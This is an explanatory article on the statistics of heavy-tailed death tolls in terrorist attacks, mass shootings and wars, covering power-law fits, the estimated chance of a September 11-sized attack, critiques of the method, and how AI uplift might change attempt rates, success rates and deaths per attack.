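# Heavy-tailed attack severity and the effect of AI assistance on the deadliest attacks

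## What heavy-tailed severity and AI uplift mean

The severity of an attack is the number of people it kills. Most terrorist attacks and other acts of mass violence kill few people or none, while a handful kill hundreds or thousands and account for a large share of the deaths. Statisticians call this kind of distribution heavy-tailed. *Estimating the Historical and Future Probabilities of Large Terrorist Events* (Clauset and Woodard, 2013) analysed 13,274 deadly terrorist attacks from 1968 to 2007. The deadliest, in New York on 11 September 2001, killed 2,749 people. The next deadliest, a coordinated truck bombing at Sinjar in Iraq in 2007, killed about 500.

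When attack severity is heavy-tailed, the total number of deaths depends largely on rare attacks, so anything that makes those attacks more frequent could raise the total substantially. AI systems such as chatbots can explain technical subjects and help with planning, and AI safety researchers want to know whether this help, which they call uplift, could lead to more of the deadliest attacks. Judging its effect requires statistics suited to very uneven death tolls and a way to split the expected harm from attacks into parts that AI could change.

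### The power law

In a heavy-tailed distribution, very large events are rare, but far more common than in a bell curve or an exponential distribution. Clauset, Young and Gleditsch (2007), in *On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events*, illustrate the difference with human height, which follows a bell curve. If the heights of Americans followed a power law with about the same average, nearly 60,000 of them would be as tall as the tallest man on record (2.72 metres), one would be as tall as the Empire State Building, and 180 million would be 17 centimetres tall.

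A power law is a heavy-tailed distribution in which the density of events of size x is proportional to x^−alpha. A smaller exponent, alpha, means a heavier tail. With an alpha of 2.4, each doubling of the death toll divides the density by about 5.3, whether from 10 deaths to 20 or from 1,000 to 2,000.

Real data seldom follow a power law down to the smallest values, as Newman explains in his review *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* (2005). Researchers therefore choose a tail threshold, x_min, and fit the curve only to events at least that large. For terrorist attacks worldwide, Clauset and Woodard use a threshold of 10 deaths and estimate alpha at 2.4, plus or minus 0.1. Attacks at or above the threshold count as severe.

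Adding up the density from x to infinity gives the survival formula, the chance that a severe attack kills at least x people:

P(X ≥ x) = (x / x_min)^−(alpha − 1)

Suppose deaths per attack follow a power law with an alpha of 2.4 above a threshold of 10 deaths. Then about 4% of attacks that kill at least 10 people kill at least 100 (10^−1.4), and about 0.16% kill at least 1,000 (100^−1.4).

The exceedance rate is the expected number of attacks per year that kill at least x people. It equals the yearly number of severe attacks multiplied by the survival formula. Between 1998 and 2002 the world had roughly 400 deadly terrorist attacks a year, and Clauset and Woodard found that on average 8.3% of deadly attacks were severe, which gives about 33 severe attacks a year. The table shows the resulting exceedance rates alongside those for an exponential distribution with the same threshold and mean.

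| Deaths, at least | Share of severe attacks, power law | Attacks a year, if 33 are severe | Share of severe attacks, exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 38% | 12.5 | 67% |
| 50 | 10.5% | 3.5 | 20% |
| 100 | 4.0% | 1.3 | 2.7% |
| 500 | 0.42% | 0.14 | 1 in 325 million |
| 1,000 | 0.16% | 0.05 | 1 in 160 quadrillion |

Up to 50 deaths, the exponential curve is more pessimistic than the power law. At 1,000 deaths, the power law implies about one attack every 19 years, while the exponential implies effectively none. An analyst who looked only at common attacks could easily pick the wrong curve without noticing.

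### Where the deaths lie

Half of all severe attacks kill fewer than about 16 people, on these figures. The mean is much higher, because a few enormous tolls pull it up. Newman gives it as

mean = x_min × (alpha − 1) / (alpha − 2)

which comes to 10 × 1.4 / 0.4, or 35 deaths. About 83% of severe attacks fall below that average.

Newman also derives the share of the total that comes from the largest events. For attacks, the deadliest fraction P accounts for a share P^((alpha − 2)/(alpha − 1)) of the deaths. With alpha at 2.4, the power is 0.286. The deadliest 1% of severe attacks, those with more than about 270 deaths, then account for about 27% of the deaths, and the deadliest 10% account for about 52%. The deadliest 20% account for 63%, which is less than under the 80–20 rule. That rule requires an alpha of about 2.16, according to *Complex systems approach to natural language* (2024).

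The exponent, alpha, determines whether the mean death toll is finite. Each tenfold increase in death toll makes attacks rarer by a factor of 10^(alpha − 1) and deadlier by a factor of 10, so the deaths in each tenfold band are 10^(2 − alpha) times those in the band below. When alpha is 2.4, that factor is 0.4. Attacks that kill between 10 and 100 people then account for 60% of the deaths, those that kill between 100 and 1,000 for 24%, and the next band for 9.5%, so the sum converges. When alpha is 2 or less, each band adds at least as many deaths as the one before, so the mean is infinite.

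The variance, which measures the spread around the mean, depends on the squares of the tolls and so gives more weight to the largest. It therefore becomes infinite at a higher alpha than the mean does, at 3 or less. Clauset and Woodard say the variance is infinite for exponents below 2, but the correct limit in their notation is 3, as both Newman and *Complex systems approach to natural language* state. Notation often causes confusion here. Taleb (2020), in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails*, uses alpha for the exponent of the survival formula, which is smaller by one, so the limit for the variance on that scale is 2.

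### Why short records mislead

With an exponent of 2.4, the distribution of severe attacks has a finite mean but an infinite variance. The usual margin of error around the mean has no stable value, because it is calculated from the standard deviation.

A short record also tends to miss the deadliest attacks, which leaves their deaths out of the average. By Newman's formulas, the expected largest death toll among n attacks grows as n^(1/(alpha − 1)), so a record with ten times as many attacks should have a worst attack about five times as deadly.

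Under ordinary conditions, the average of a long record is about as likely to fall above the true mean as below it, because the errors approach a bell curve. *Dynamic sampling bias and overdispersion induced by skewed offspring distributions* (2021) summarises a theorem that, with infinite variance, the errors instead approach a lopsided "stable" distribution. *The lower tail problem for homogeneous functionals of stable processes* shows that a one-sided stable variable of index a has a 1 − 1/a chance of lying above its mean. Here the index is alpha − 1, or 1.4, so the chance is 29%, and about 71% of long records of severe attacks would average below the true mean.

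Longer records shrink the error, but slowly. The same theorem implies that halving the error takes about 11 times as many attacks, compared with four times as many for a distribution with finite variance. *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables* (2020) concludes that in this range of exponents, reliable averages often need more observations than anyone has.

The sample average is still statistically unbiased. The 29% of records that overestimate the true average contain a very large attack, and they overestimate it by enough to balance the many small underestimates. *Sampling from naturally truncated power laws* (2009) describes a far stronger effect, in which the typical sample average is a small fraction of the true one, but that effect applies to exponents below 2.

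Taleb's remedy is to estimate the exponent first and calculate the mean from it, because every attack in the tail helps estimate the exponent, while the mean depends on attacks that may not have happened yet. For severe terrorist attacks, this method gives a mean of 35 deaths per attack, ranging from 30 (alpha = 2.5) to 43 (alpha = 2.3). It assumes that the curve keeps its shape beyond the largest attack on record. About 6% of the deaths in the calculation come from attacks that kill more than 10,000 people, and no attack in Clauset and Woodard's data killed close to that many.

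The curve must also end somewhere, because no war can kill more people than are alive. Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, point out that the true mean of war deaths must therefore be finite, even where the fitted exponent implies an infinite one. Attacks usually have a tighter limit, which depends on the attack mode, such as shooting, bombing, poisoning or spreading a disease. This limit, the severity cap, is the largest death toll the mode can physically produce. A gunman can kill only people within range, whereas an infectious disease can reach people far from where it started.

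The cap affects the mean more when the exponent, alpha, is smaller. With an alpha of 2.4, a cap of 10,000 deaths lowers the mean only from 35 to about 33. With an alpha of 1.8, the mean is about 160 deaths if no attack can kill more than 10,000 people, and about 460 if the limit is a million.

### Uplift

Uplift is how much more a person can do with AI than with other tools, such as the internet. A chatbot provides no uplift when it answers a question that a search engine would have answered just as quickly, even if the answer looks alarming.

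An uplift trial measures how much AI helps by randomly assigning people to work with or without it and comparing their results. In studies of chemical and biological risk, the group without AI usually keeps basic internet access, according to *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting such tests. That baseline is becoming hard to keep constant because search engines now include AI features and participants can open a commercial chatbot at home. The comparison group may therefore get some of the help that the trial is meant to measure.

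Organisations also use the word "uplift" differently. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) compares several definitions. Researchers at RAND, an American policy research organisation, count any gain in human performance from access to AI. The UK's AI Safety Institute used the term with harmful tasks and bad actors in mind. OpenAI seldom used it, and applied it to gains from one model version to the next, which involve no human comparison. To interpret an uplift figure, a reader needs to know who performed which task and what tools the comparison group had.

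### Attempts, success and deaths

Uplift describes a person's ability, and ability is not yet harm. The link between them is a product of three factors:

annual harm = attempts per year × chance of success × deaths per success

The expression predates concern about AI. RAND's *Estimating Terrorism Risk*, written to help the US government divide security money among cities, defines risk as threat × vulnerability × consequence. These terms are the probability of an attack, the probability that an attack does damage, and the expected damage if it does. The product gives the risk from one type of attack, and the total risk is the sum across types.

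The attempt rate is the number of aspiring attackers who start a serious effort each year, often given per million people. An aspiring attacker is a person or group that wants to cause mass casualties and has begun to act on that aim. Many of the models cover lone attackers, meaning one person or a group of at most five, acting without direction from an organisation or state. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) splits the attempt rate into the number of actors and the number of attempts each makes in a year.

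An attack's chance of success is often the product of the chances of each step in a risk chain, the sequence of steps an attacker has to complete. If a chain has five steps and each succeeds half the time, the attack succeeds about 3% of the time. Raising each step's chance to 60% brings the total to nearly 8%, so modest help at every step can more than double the chance of success. Help with only one step does much less if the others stay hard.

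Suppose there are 20 attempts a year, each with a 5% chance of success, and a successful attack kills 35 people on average. The expected toll is then 35 deaths a year. Doubling any one of these factors doubles that toll, though the three changes would not affect the distribution of death tolls in the same way. AI could plausibly increase the number of attempts by persuading people that an attack is within their reach, the chance of success by correcting mistakes, and the deaths per success by helping a capable attacker choose a more lethal plan.

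There is some evidence that greater capability can increase the number of attacks without making each one deadlier. *Danger Zone*, a review of research on terrorism risk from West Point's Combating Terrorism Center, quotes a study of nearly 400 terrorist groups active between 1968 and 2008. Groups attacked more often as they grew and gained experience, but their individual attacks became no deadlier. These were organisations without modern AI, so the pattern may not hold for a lone attacker using a chatbot.

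Work on cyberattacks bears more directly on the effect of AI, though it measures harm in money. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) models nine kinds of attack. In seven of the models, the AI systems of the time raised expected harm above a baseline with little or no AI, and no single factor explained most of the rise. The inputs were judgements from nine human experts for one model and from language models acting as experts for the wider set. The researchers advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. The result supports keeping the factors separate, but it is much weaker evidence of how much AI changes any of them.

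The factors can move in opposite directions. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), also on cyberattacks, assumes that AI draws less skilled people towards the most difficult intrusions, where most of them fail. If 10 skilled attackers succeed 20% of the time, and 40 newcomers who succeed 5% of the time join them, the average success rate drops from 20% to 8%. That drop alone would suggest that attackers were getting worse, but the number of successes doubles from two to four.

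Annual harm is an average, so it doesn't distinguish frequent small attacks from rare large ones. Thirty-five attacks a year that kill one person each and one attack a century that kills 3,500 both come to 35 deaths a year. RAND's analysts acknowledge that the expected value often misrepresents the risk of rare and extreme events, but they used it anyway for simplicity and because estimates of the tail depend heavily on assumptions. The exceedance rate for attacks that kill at least 1,000 people does distinguish the two cases, since it is zero in the first and 0.01 a year in the second.

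## Terrorist attacks since 1968 and the odds of another September 11

Until the mid-2000s, researchers who studied terrorism statistically mostly tried to predict where and how often attacks would happen, and treated the deadliest ones as outliers. In 2005, Clauset and Young, two computer scientists at the University of New Mexico, studied the size of attacks instead in *Scale Invariance in Global Terrorism*. They used the database of the National Memorial Institute for the Prevention of Terrorism (MIPT), which continued an older RAND chronology going back to 1968. By January 2005 it held 19,907 attacks, of which 7,088 had injured or killed at least one person. Above a threshold of 8 deaths, the death tolls followed a power law with an exponent of 2.21.

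Clauset and colleagues repeated the analysis in 2007 with 9,101 deadly attacks. They found an exponent of 2.38, plus or minus 0.06, for the 547 attacks that killed at least 12 people. They also took an existing model that predicts the number of attacks in a country from its political system, income and past conflicts, and refitted it to predict deaths. Its highest prediction for any single attack was under 10 deaths, while the deadliest attack in the data killed 2,749 people.

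### Weapons, countries and periods

A worldwide power law could appear only because very different attacks are mixed together, so the 2007 paper also fitted attacks with each type of weapon separately, measuring severity in casualties (people killed or injured).

| Weapon | Share of attacks | Exponent | Threshold (casualties) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explosives | 44.8% | 2.52 | 49 |
| Firearms | 42.3% | 2.37 | 5 |
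| Other or unknown | 9.2% | 2.17 | 5 |
| Knives | 2.3% | 2.6 | 3 |
| Fire | 1.2% | 1.9 | 2 |
| Chemical or biological | 0.2% | 1.5 | 1 |

A power law described every group, though with different exponents. The fit for explosives starts only at 49 casualties. Bombs are more likely than other weapons to hurt a moderate or large number of people, so small bombings are much less common than the fitted curve would imply if extended below 49. The very heavy tail for chemical and biological weapons is based on 19 attacks. The largest was the sarin attack on the Tokyo subway, and its casualty count in the database is too high, according to the paper.

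Members of the OECD, which are mostly wealthy states, suffered 11% of the attacks, but their attacks had a heavier tail, with an exponent of 2.02 against 2.51 elsewhere. At those exponents, attacks with ten times the casualties are about 10 times rarer in the OECD and 32 times rarer outside it. Technology may be part of the reason, but eight countries accounted for 84% of the OECD's attacks, which suggests that politics matters too.

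The exponent for deaths also changed over time. In two-year windows, it hovered around 2 until 1998 and around 2.5 afterwards. The database began covering domestic attacks systematically in 1998, so the shift probably reflects the wider coverage more than any change in terrorism. The fit was very good in 41% of the windows but only middling in another 49%, perhaps because attacks close together in time are related.

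The pattern did not hold when the researchers split attacks by world region or by tactic, such as assassination or hostage-taking, according to Clauset and Wiegel (2009) in *A generalized aggregation-disintegration model for the frequency of severe terrorist attacks*.

### The chance of a September 11

In 2013 Clauset and Woodard estimated the chance that the record from 1968 to 2007 would contain at least one attack as deadly as the September 11 attack on New York, which killed 2,749 people. To do this, they removed that attack from the data and fitted a distribution to the tail of what remained.

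They chose the threshold by trying different values and keeping the one that left the smallest maximum gap between the data and the fitted curve (the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance). This gave a threshold of 10 deaths and an exponent of 2.4. To test the fit, they compared the gap with those that random sampling from a true power law would produce. The test gave p = 0.40, meaning that about 40% of artificial samples fit at least as badly as the real data. The power law therefore passed, but this does not prove that it is the right curve.

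The main estimate is easy to reproduce by hand. The database has 994 attacks with at least 10 deaths. For each one, the survival formula gives the chance of reaching 2,749 deaths:

(2,749 / 10)^−1.4 = 0.00038, or about 1 in 2,600

The expected number of such attacks is 994 × 0.00038, or about 0.38. If attacks are independent, the chance of at least one is

1 − e^−0.38 = 0.32

The threshold affects the estimate even in this simple version. Clauset's post *What is the probability of a 9/11-size terrorist attack?* (2011) describes a 2009 report for the US Department of Defense that put the chance at 23%. The report applied the power law to every attack that killed at least one person. With an exponent of 2.4, that curve predicts that 4% of deadly attacks kill at least 10 people, but the actual figure over the 40 years was 7.5%. The curve therefore undercounts the attacks that could have become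 catastrophes by nearly half.

The exponent matters more. Lowering it from 2.4 to 2.3 raises the hand estimate to 49%, and raising it to 2.5 lowers the estimate to 20%. Clauset and Woodard accounted for this uncertainty with a bootstrap, which uses the existing data to simulate other records that could have occurred. They drew attacks at random from the database, putting each one back after drawing it, until they had a new record of the same length. They then fitted the tail to that record, calculated the chance of a September 11, and repeated the process 10,000 times. The average of the 10,000 results is their estimate, and the spread gives a 90% interval.

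| Curve above the threshold | Chance of at least one, 1968–2007 | 90% interval | Deadly attacks per September 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power law, threshold re-estimated each time | 35% | 18–67% | 29,000 |
| Power law, threshold fixed at 10 | 30% | 20–41% | 37,000 |
| Stretched exponential | 19% | 12–27% | 64,000 |
| Log-normal | 11% | 6–17% | 111,000 |

Re-estimating the threshold widened the interval because the distribution curves slightly before it reaches the tail. In 15% of the resampled records, the estimated threshold was 4 or 5 deaths and the exponent averaged 2.21, which implies a much heavier tail.

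The headline result of 11–35% is the range of the four averages. With their intervals included, the range is 6–67%. Clauset and Woodard would have called September 11 an outlier if its chance had been below 1%, but the chance was well above that under all four curves.

### Two other curves that fit

The log-normal and the stretched exponential are also heavy-tailed. In a log-normal distribution, the logarithm of the death toll follows a bell curve. In a stretched exponential, the chance of more than x deaths falls exponentially with a power of x. When that power is below 1, the tail is heavier than an ordinary exponential's.

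Clauset's earlier papers had rejected the log-normal. The 2013 paper compares the curves only above 10 deaths, using a likelihood ratio, which measures how much more probable the data are under one curve than another. Compared with the power law, the log-normal fit very slightly better (p = 0.78) and the stretched exponential slightly worse (p = 0.44), but differences that small could easily be chance. The three curves almost coincide between 10 and about 500 deaths, where nearly all the data lie.

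The three curves diverge beyond that range. With 2,000 deadly attacks a year, roughly the level of 2007, an attack the size of September 11 would occur about every 19 years under the power law with a fixed threshold, every 32 years under the stretched exponential and every 55 years under the log-normal. The gap widens at larger death tolls, because a tenfold increase in deaths always makes an attack about 25 times rarer under the power law, while under the other two curves that factor grows with the size of the attack. An attack that kills 100,000 people could therefore be conceivable under one curve and practically impossible under another that fits the record just as well.

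### International attacks and weapon types

International attacks, in which attacker and target come from different countries, had a much heavier tail. Their exponent was 1.93 ± 0.04, and the power law held from a single death upwards. They made up only 12% of the database, but the chance of at least one attack as deadly as September 11 over the period was 48% from international attacks alone. Because the exponent is below 2, the average death toll under this power law is infinite unless severity is capped.

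This fit uses attacks from before 1998, when the database mainly covered international ones. Compilers looking abroad for noteworthy incidents may have missed small attacks more often than large ones, which would make the tail look heavier than it was. The paper does not establish how much of the difference is due to this possible bias.

Explosives were the weapon most likely to produce an attack of September 11 size, with a 37% chance, followed by fire at 14% and firearms at 12%. Chemical and biological weapons had a 2.3% chance because attacks with them were rare, even though their severity distribution had a heavy tail. Knives had a 0.9% chance. These figures ignore physical limits on how many people one attack can kill. The firearms figure, for example, comes from extending the fitted curve to 2,749 deaths, far more than in any shooting in the data.

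### Objections to the method

*The Annals of Applied Statistics* published the paper with six commentaries, all titled *Discussion of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"*. The most damaging, by Reich and Porter (2013), concerned the threshold. They replaced the power law with the generalized Pareto distribution, a standard tool for modeling floods and storms. Its second adjustable parameter lets it take the form of a power law, an exponential or a curve with a fixed maximum, depending on the data. Like Clauset and Woodard, they left out September 11, and they tried three thresholds.

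| Threshold (deaths) | Attacks above it | Chance of a September 11, 1968–2007 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 853 | 8.9% |
| 50 | 102 | 1% |
| 100 | 33 | about 0 |

At the highest threshold, September 11 does look like an outlier. Reich and Porter compared the problem to extreme rainfall in the southern United States, where thunderstorms produce most rain but tropical storms produce the extremes. Studying thunderstorms would teach an analyst little about tropical storms, and studying attacks that kill 11 people may teach as little about attacks that kill thousands.

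Their result is fragile too. Only 33 attacks determine the last row, and the 90% interval for the shape of the tail runs from a curve with a fixed maximum to a power law with an exponent of 5. Leaving out September 11 makes the tail look lighter, as removing the largest observation always does, and the effect is greater when 33 attacks remain than when 853 do. Reich and Porter acknowledged that the power-law estimate depends much less on the threshold than their own estimate does.

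Mohler (2013) found a similar bend among bombings. When Mohler allowed the exponent to change at 80 deaths, the estimated chance that a bombing would reach September 11's toll fell from 37% to about 4%. The evidence for the change was modest (p = 0.07), and Mohler had picked the breakpoint by eye. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance can miss such a bend because it mostly reflects the middle of the tail, where the data are plentiful, so a curve can score well while fitting the 40 or 50 deadliest attacks poorly.

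Mohler also used the fitted curve to calculate how deadly the worst of 994 severe attacks could be. With an exponent of 2.4, that attack has a 5% chance of killing more than about 12,000 people and a 1% chance of killing more than 37,000. With an exponent of 2.2, those thresholds rise to 37,000 and 130,000. If guns and knives cannot kill that many people, a single uncapped power law cannot be right for all weapons. Schoenberg (2013) suggested a tapered Pareto distribution, which follows a power law at first and then drops off exponentially. Seismologists use it for earthquakes, and under it September 11 might be an outlier.

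Critics also objected to the assumption that all attacks are independent draws from one unchanging worldwide process. Gill (2013) thought this clearly false, because home-grown terrorism in Western Europe had declined along with groups such as the Provisional IRA, while India had become a major target. Gill read the two clusters of thresholds in the bootstrap as a sign that the data mix two or more eras. The databases also record only attacks that took place, so they contain little about plots that police stopped or attackers abandoned.

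Schoenberg added that a good power-law fit is not evidence that attacks are independent, since related attacks can produce the same curve. If the largest attacks tend to cluster in the same years, the chance of at least one such attack could be lower even if the expected number stayed at 0.38.

White (2013) used assassinations of American presidents to show how far history can mislead forecasters. A forecaster in 1864 would have expected none over the next 40 years, because there had been none, but three presidents were killed by 1901. A forecaster in 1902 who relied on the previous 40 years would have expected five in the twentieth century, but there was one.

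Cui, Rohe and Zhang (2013) tested the intervals on artificial data with known true values. A 90% interval should contain the true value 90% of the time. The intervals roughly achieved this in four of the six set-ups, but in the other two they contained the true value only 64% and 71% of the time. In one of those two, the data were close to a power law but did not follow one exactly, and the method tended to set the threshold too low and estimate too heavy a tail.

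As a check, Clauset and Woodard also applied their method to the Global Terrorism Database, a separate collection that defines terrorism more broadly and includes 38,255 deadly attacks from 1970 to 2007. The best fit had an exponent of 2.91 above 39 deaths, which means a lighter tail than in their original data. It failed the goodness-of-fit test, possibly because many reported tolls are round numbers such as 100 or 200. The estimated chance of an attack on the scale of September 11 was 53%, with an interval from 12% to 85%, so their conclusion that such an attack was not a fluke still held.

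In their reply, *Rejoinder of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"* (2013), Clauset and Woodard accepted that statisticians have no agreed way to choose a threshold. Raising it shrinks the sample, and a flexible curve can then fit chance patterns in a few dozen attacks. They argued that the power law is less prone to this because it is less flexible. They said that their method does not require independence and could incorporate correlations between attacks if someone measured them. They also argued that researchers had proposed explanations of how terrorism could produce a power law, but none for the rival curves.

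### Why attacks might follow a power law

One explanation, from Clauset, Young and Gleditsch's 2007 paper, is that deadlier attacks take longer to prepare, and few plots survive long preparation. Suppose that a plot's potential death toll grows exponentially with planning time, while its chance of surviving arrest, accident or a change of heart shrinks exponentially. If the two rates are equal, a plot ten times as deadly is one-tenth as likely to survive, which gives an exponent of 2. An exponent of 2.4 requires the chance of survival to shrink at 1.4 times the rate at which the potential death toll grows.

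The better-known explanation is the fission-fusion model, in which attackers form groups that merge and break apart. Johnson, Spagat and colleagues (2005), in *From old wars to new wars and global terrorism*, developed it for insurgencies from a model of herd behaviour among stock traders. Clauset and Wiegel later worked out a more general version, which makes five assumptions:

1. A large, constant pool of N people is inclined towards terrorism, and newcomers replace anyone who leaves.
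2. These people form cells of any size, including cells of one.
3. Any two cells can merge, with a probability proportional to the product of their sizes, because that is the number of possible personal links between them.
4. Cells sometimes collapse, and their members then start again alone.
5. Every cell is equally likely to attack, and the death toll is proportional to its size.

After a while the number of cells of each size settles down. Let m_k be the number of people in cells of size k. New cells of that size come from mergers of smaller ones, and existing cells disappear when they merge with others. Collapses are too rare to matter at ordinary sizes if N is large, though they keep supplying people who are alone. Gains and losses balance when

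½ × (m_1 m_(k−1) + m_2 m_(k−2) + … + m_(k−1) m_1) = N × m_k

for every k of 2 or more. The solution has half of the people alone, an eighth in pairs, a sixteenth in threes and 5/128 in fours. For large cells, m_k falls as k^−1.5. Dividing by k turns people into cells, so the number of cells falls as k^−2.5. Because tolls are proportional to cell size, deaths per attack follow a power law with an exponent of 2.5, close to the measured 2.4.

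The result does not depend on how cells collapse. Clauset and Wiegel concluded that breaking up cells might do little to change the long-run pattern of attacks unless governments also shrank the pool of recruits, but that making it harder for cells to merge could have a strong effect. The exponent depends on how cells merge. If the probability of a merger rises with the product of the cells' sizes raised to the power a, the exponent is a + 1.5, so a = 0.9 would match 2.4 exactly.

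However, matching one number is weak evidence, and Clauset and Wiegel said the assumptions were strong and largely untested. The fifth assumption is the most doubtful. The Oklahoma City bombing of 1995 killed 168 people and was mainly the work of two men, so a small cell can carry out a very deadly attack. *Universal patterns underlying ongoing wars and terrorism*, a later paper by Johnson's group, extended the model to several competing groups and obtained exponents from 1.5 to 3.5. That range includes every exponent in the fits above, which makes the agreement less impressive. Clauset, Young and Gleditsch also doubted that 2.5 was universal, because the exponent varied so much between weapons and between countries.

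Recent work still uses the model. *Simple fusion-fission quantifies Israel-Palestine violence and suggests multi-adversary solution* (2024) predicts exponents between 2.0 and 2.5 and reports that conflict and terrorism data from the region broadly fall in that range. It calculates that, with an exponent of 2, if an event with 100 casualties has a 10% chance, one with 1,000 has a 0.1% chance. That ratio applies to events of exactly those sizes. If 10% were the chance of at least 100 casualties, the chance of at least 1,000 would be 1%. *Patterns in Conflict Dynamics in Yemen and Syria* (2026) applies the same approach to two more conflicts and says it deliberately averages over their politics, geography and economics.

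### The forecast for 2012–2021

Clauset and Woodard also forecast the chance of at least one attack as large as September 11 from 2012 to 2021, this time keeping the 2001 attack in the data. The largest unknown was how many attacks there would be, so they used three scenarios. Deadly attacks in the MIPT database had risen from 180 in 1999 to 3,555 in 2006, largely because of the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan.

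| Deadly attacks a year | Power law | Stretched exponential | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 (optimistic) | 12% | 7% | 4% |
| 2,000 (status quo) | 46% | 31% | 19% |
| 10,000 (pessimistic) | 94% | 82% | 64% |

The status quo scenario implies about 1,650 severe attacks over the decade. Mohler used the Global Terrorism Database to model how the attack rate rose and fell, and put most of the probability on a total between 1,000 and 3,000.

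No single attack in those ten years killed as many as 2,749 people. The deadliest was probably the massacre at Camp Speicher in Iraq in June 2014, when Islamic State murdered air force cadets and soldiers it had captured. The table lists some of the deadliest attacks since 1968, including one from after the forecast period.

| Attack | Deaths |
|---|---|
| Hijacked aircraft, New York, September 2001 | 2,749 |
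| Camp Speicher massacre, Iraq, June 2014 | about 1,100–1,700 |
| Hamas-led attack on southern Israel, October 2023 | about 1,200 |
| Massacre of Tutsi refugees, Rwanda, April 1994 | 1,180 |
| Badush prison massacre, Iraq, June 2014 | at least 600 |
| Truck bombing, Mogadishu, October 2017 | 587 |
| Truck bombings, Sinjar, Iraq, August 2007 | about 500 |

The count depends on what qualifies as one attack. The MIPT database made a separate entry for each target, city and day, so September 11 has three entries. Under that rule, the October 2023 attack would have dozens, the largest being the massacre at the Nova music festival, which killed more than 360 people. Islamic State's assault on the Yazidis around Sinjar in August 2014 killed roughly 3,000 people by some estimates, more than September 11 did in New York. It lasted several days and covered many villages, and some victims died of thirst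 or exposure while fleeing. Counting it as one attack would reverse the result of the forecast.

It is also hard to say which scenario came true, because the MIPT database ended before the decade began. The Global Terrorism Database recorded nearly 17,000 attacks in 2014, the worst year, but it had recorded almost three times as many deadly attacks as MIPT in the years that both covered. Even if every attack in 2014 had been deadly, dividing by that ratio would give about 6,000 on MIPT's scale, well short of the pessimistic scenario.

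Under the status quo scenario, the power law gave a 54% chance of a decade without another September 11, and the log-normal gave an 81% chance. The absence of such an attack favours the log-normal by a factor of only 1.5, too little to choose between them. In the same scenario, a power law with an exponent of 2.4 implies about 2.6 attacks in the decade with at least 1,000 deaths. If Camp Speicher was the only one, there were fewer than forecast, but one or none would still occur about a quarter of the time.

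Newer fits mostly support the power-law shape. Spagat, Johnson and van Weezel (2018), in *Fundamental patterns and predictions of event size distributions in modern wars and terrorist campaigns*, found similar power laws in data on armed conflicts from 1989 to 2016 and in the attacks of individual terrorist organisations from 1998 to 2016. *Common Statistical Patterns in Urban Terrorism* (2019) reports a power law in deaths per attack in individual cities, using the Global Terrorism Database for 2002 to 2014. Both studies look at parts of the record, so they are weaker evidence on whether 2.4 is still the right exponent worldwide.

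## Death tolls in mass shootings, battles and wars

Death tolls in other kinds of mass violence are also heavy-tailed, but their exponents vary widely. The last column of the table shows how much rarer events are when the death toll is ten times as high.

| Kind of violence | Threshold (deaths) | Exponent | Tenfold toll is rarer by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terrorist attacks worldwide, 1968–2007 | 10 | 2.4 | 25 times |
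| US mass public shootings, 1976–2020 | 4 | about 3.3 | 200 times |
| US school shootings, 1900–2023 | none | 2.6 | 38 times |
| Single events in armed conflicts, 1989–2016 | varies | 2.5 on average | 32 times |
| Wars between states, 1823–2003 | about 7,000 | 1.5 | 3.4 times |
| Wars and mass killings, AD 1–2015 | 25,000 | 1.7 | 4.6 times |

### Mass shootings

*The Nature, Trends, Correlates, and Prevention of Mass Public Shootings in America* (Fox, 2021) describes a database of 165 shootings from 1976 to 2020. Each killed at least four people, not counting the attacker, in a public place within 24 hours. The database excludes shootings connected with robbery, gangs or the drug trade. The average toll was 7.1 deaths, and the largest was 60, at a concert in Las Vegas in 2017.

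The average of 7.1 deaths gives a rough exponent. By Newman's formula, a power law that starts at 4 deaths has that mean when alpha is about 3.3. Under that power law, 72% of the shootings would kill six people or fewer. The actual share between 1976 and 2012 was 76%, which is close but does not rule out other curves.

Fox's team forecast the deadliest shootings with three curves: a power law, a stretched exponential and a log-normal. They used 156 shootings up to 2018 and borrowed Clauset and Woodard's method of setting optimistic and pessimistic scenarios for the number of attacks. Grant Duwe, a member of the team, presented these ten-year results in the National Institute of Justice's *Advancing Understanding, and Informing Prevention of Public Mass Shootings*, a webinar:

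| At least one shooting with | Optimistic | Pessimistic |
|---|---|---|
| 49 deaths (Orlando, 2016) | 38% | 51% |
| 60 deaths (Las Vegas, 2017) | 26% | 37% |
| 75 deaths | 16% | 24% |
| 100 deaths | 9% | 13% |

In both scenarios, shootings with at least 100 deaths are about a fifth as common as those with at least 49, which again corresponds to an exponent of about 3.3. For terrorist attacks, with an exponent of 2.4, they would be 2.7 times less common. Mass shootings therefore seem to have a lighter tail than terrorism as a whole, though Duwe said the estimates depended strongly on which curve is used and where the tail begins. Fox gives a 30% chance of another shooting as deadly as the one in Las Vegas before 2040, with a 90% interval from 8% to 72%.

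The death toll of the deadliest shooting so far is a poor estimate of the severity cap. Lankford and Silver (2020) point out that the American record of 32 deaths, set at Virginia Tech in 2007, was broken twice in about a decade, with 49 deaths in Orlando and then 58 in Las Vegas, where two more victims later died of their injuries.

The number of shootings with few deaths in a database depends on its inclusion rules. *Describing a “mass shooting”* compares five databases for 2017, whose counts range from 11 shootings to 346. The highest count comes from the Gun Violence Archive, which requires at least four people to be shot but does not require any deaths. Its incidents average about one death each.

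Missing data can also distort the shape of the distribution. Only 40% of the foreign mass shootings on one widely used list killed six people or fewer, compared with 76% of the American ones. *Estimating the Global Prevalence of Mass Public Shootings* (Duwe, Sanders and colleagues, 2023) attributes such gaps mainly to news coverage, which often misses smaller attacks abroad. A curve fitted to that list would have too heavy a tail. The Rockefeller Institute of Government, in a factsheet covering 2000 to 2025, counts 121 mass shootings in the United States and 99 in 73 other highly developed countries. Its totals give similar averages of 7.8 and 8.1 deaths per shooting.

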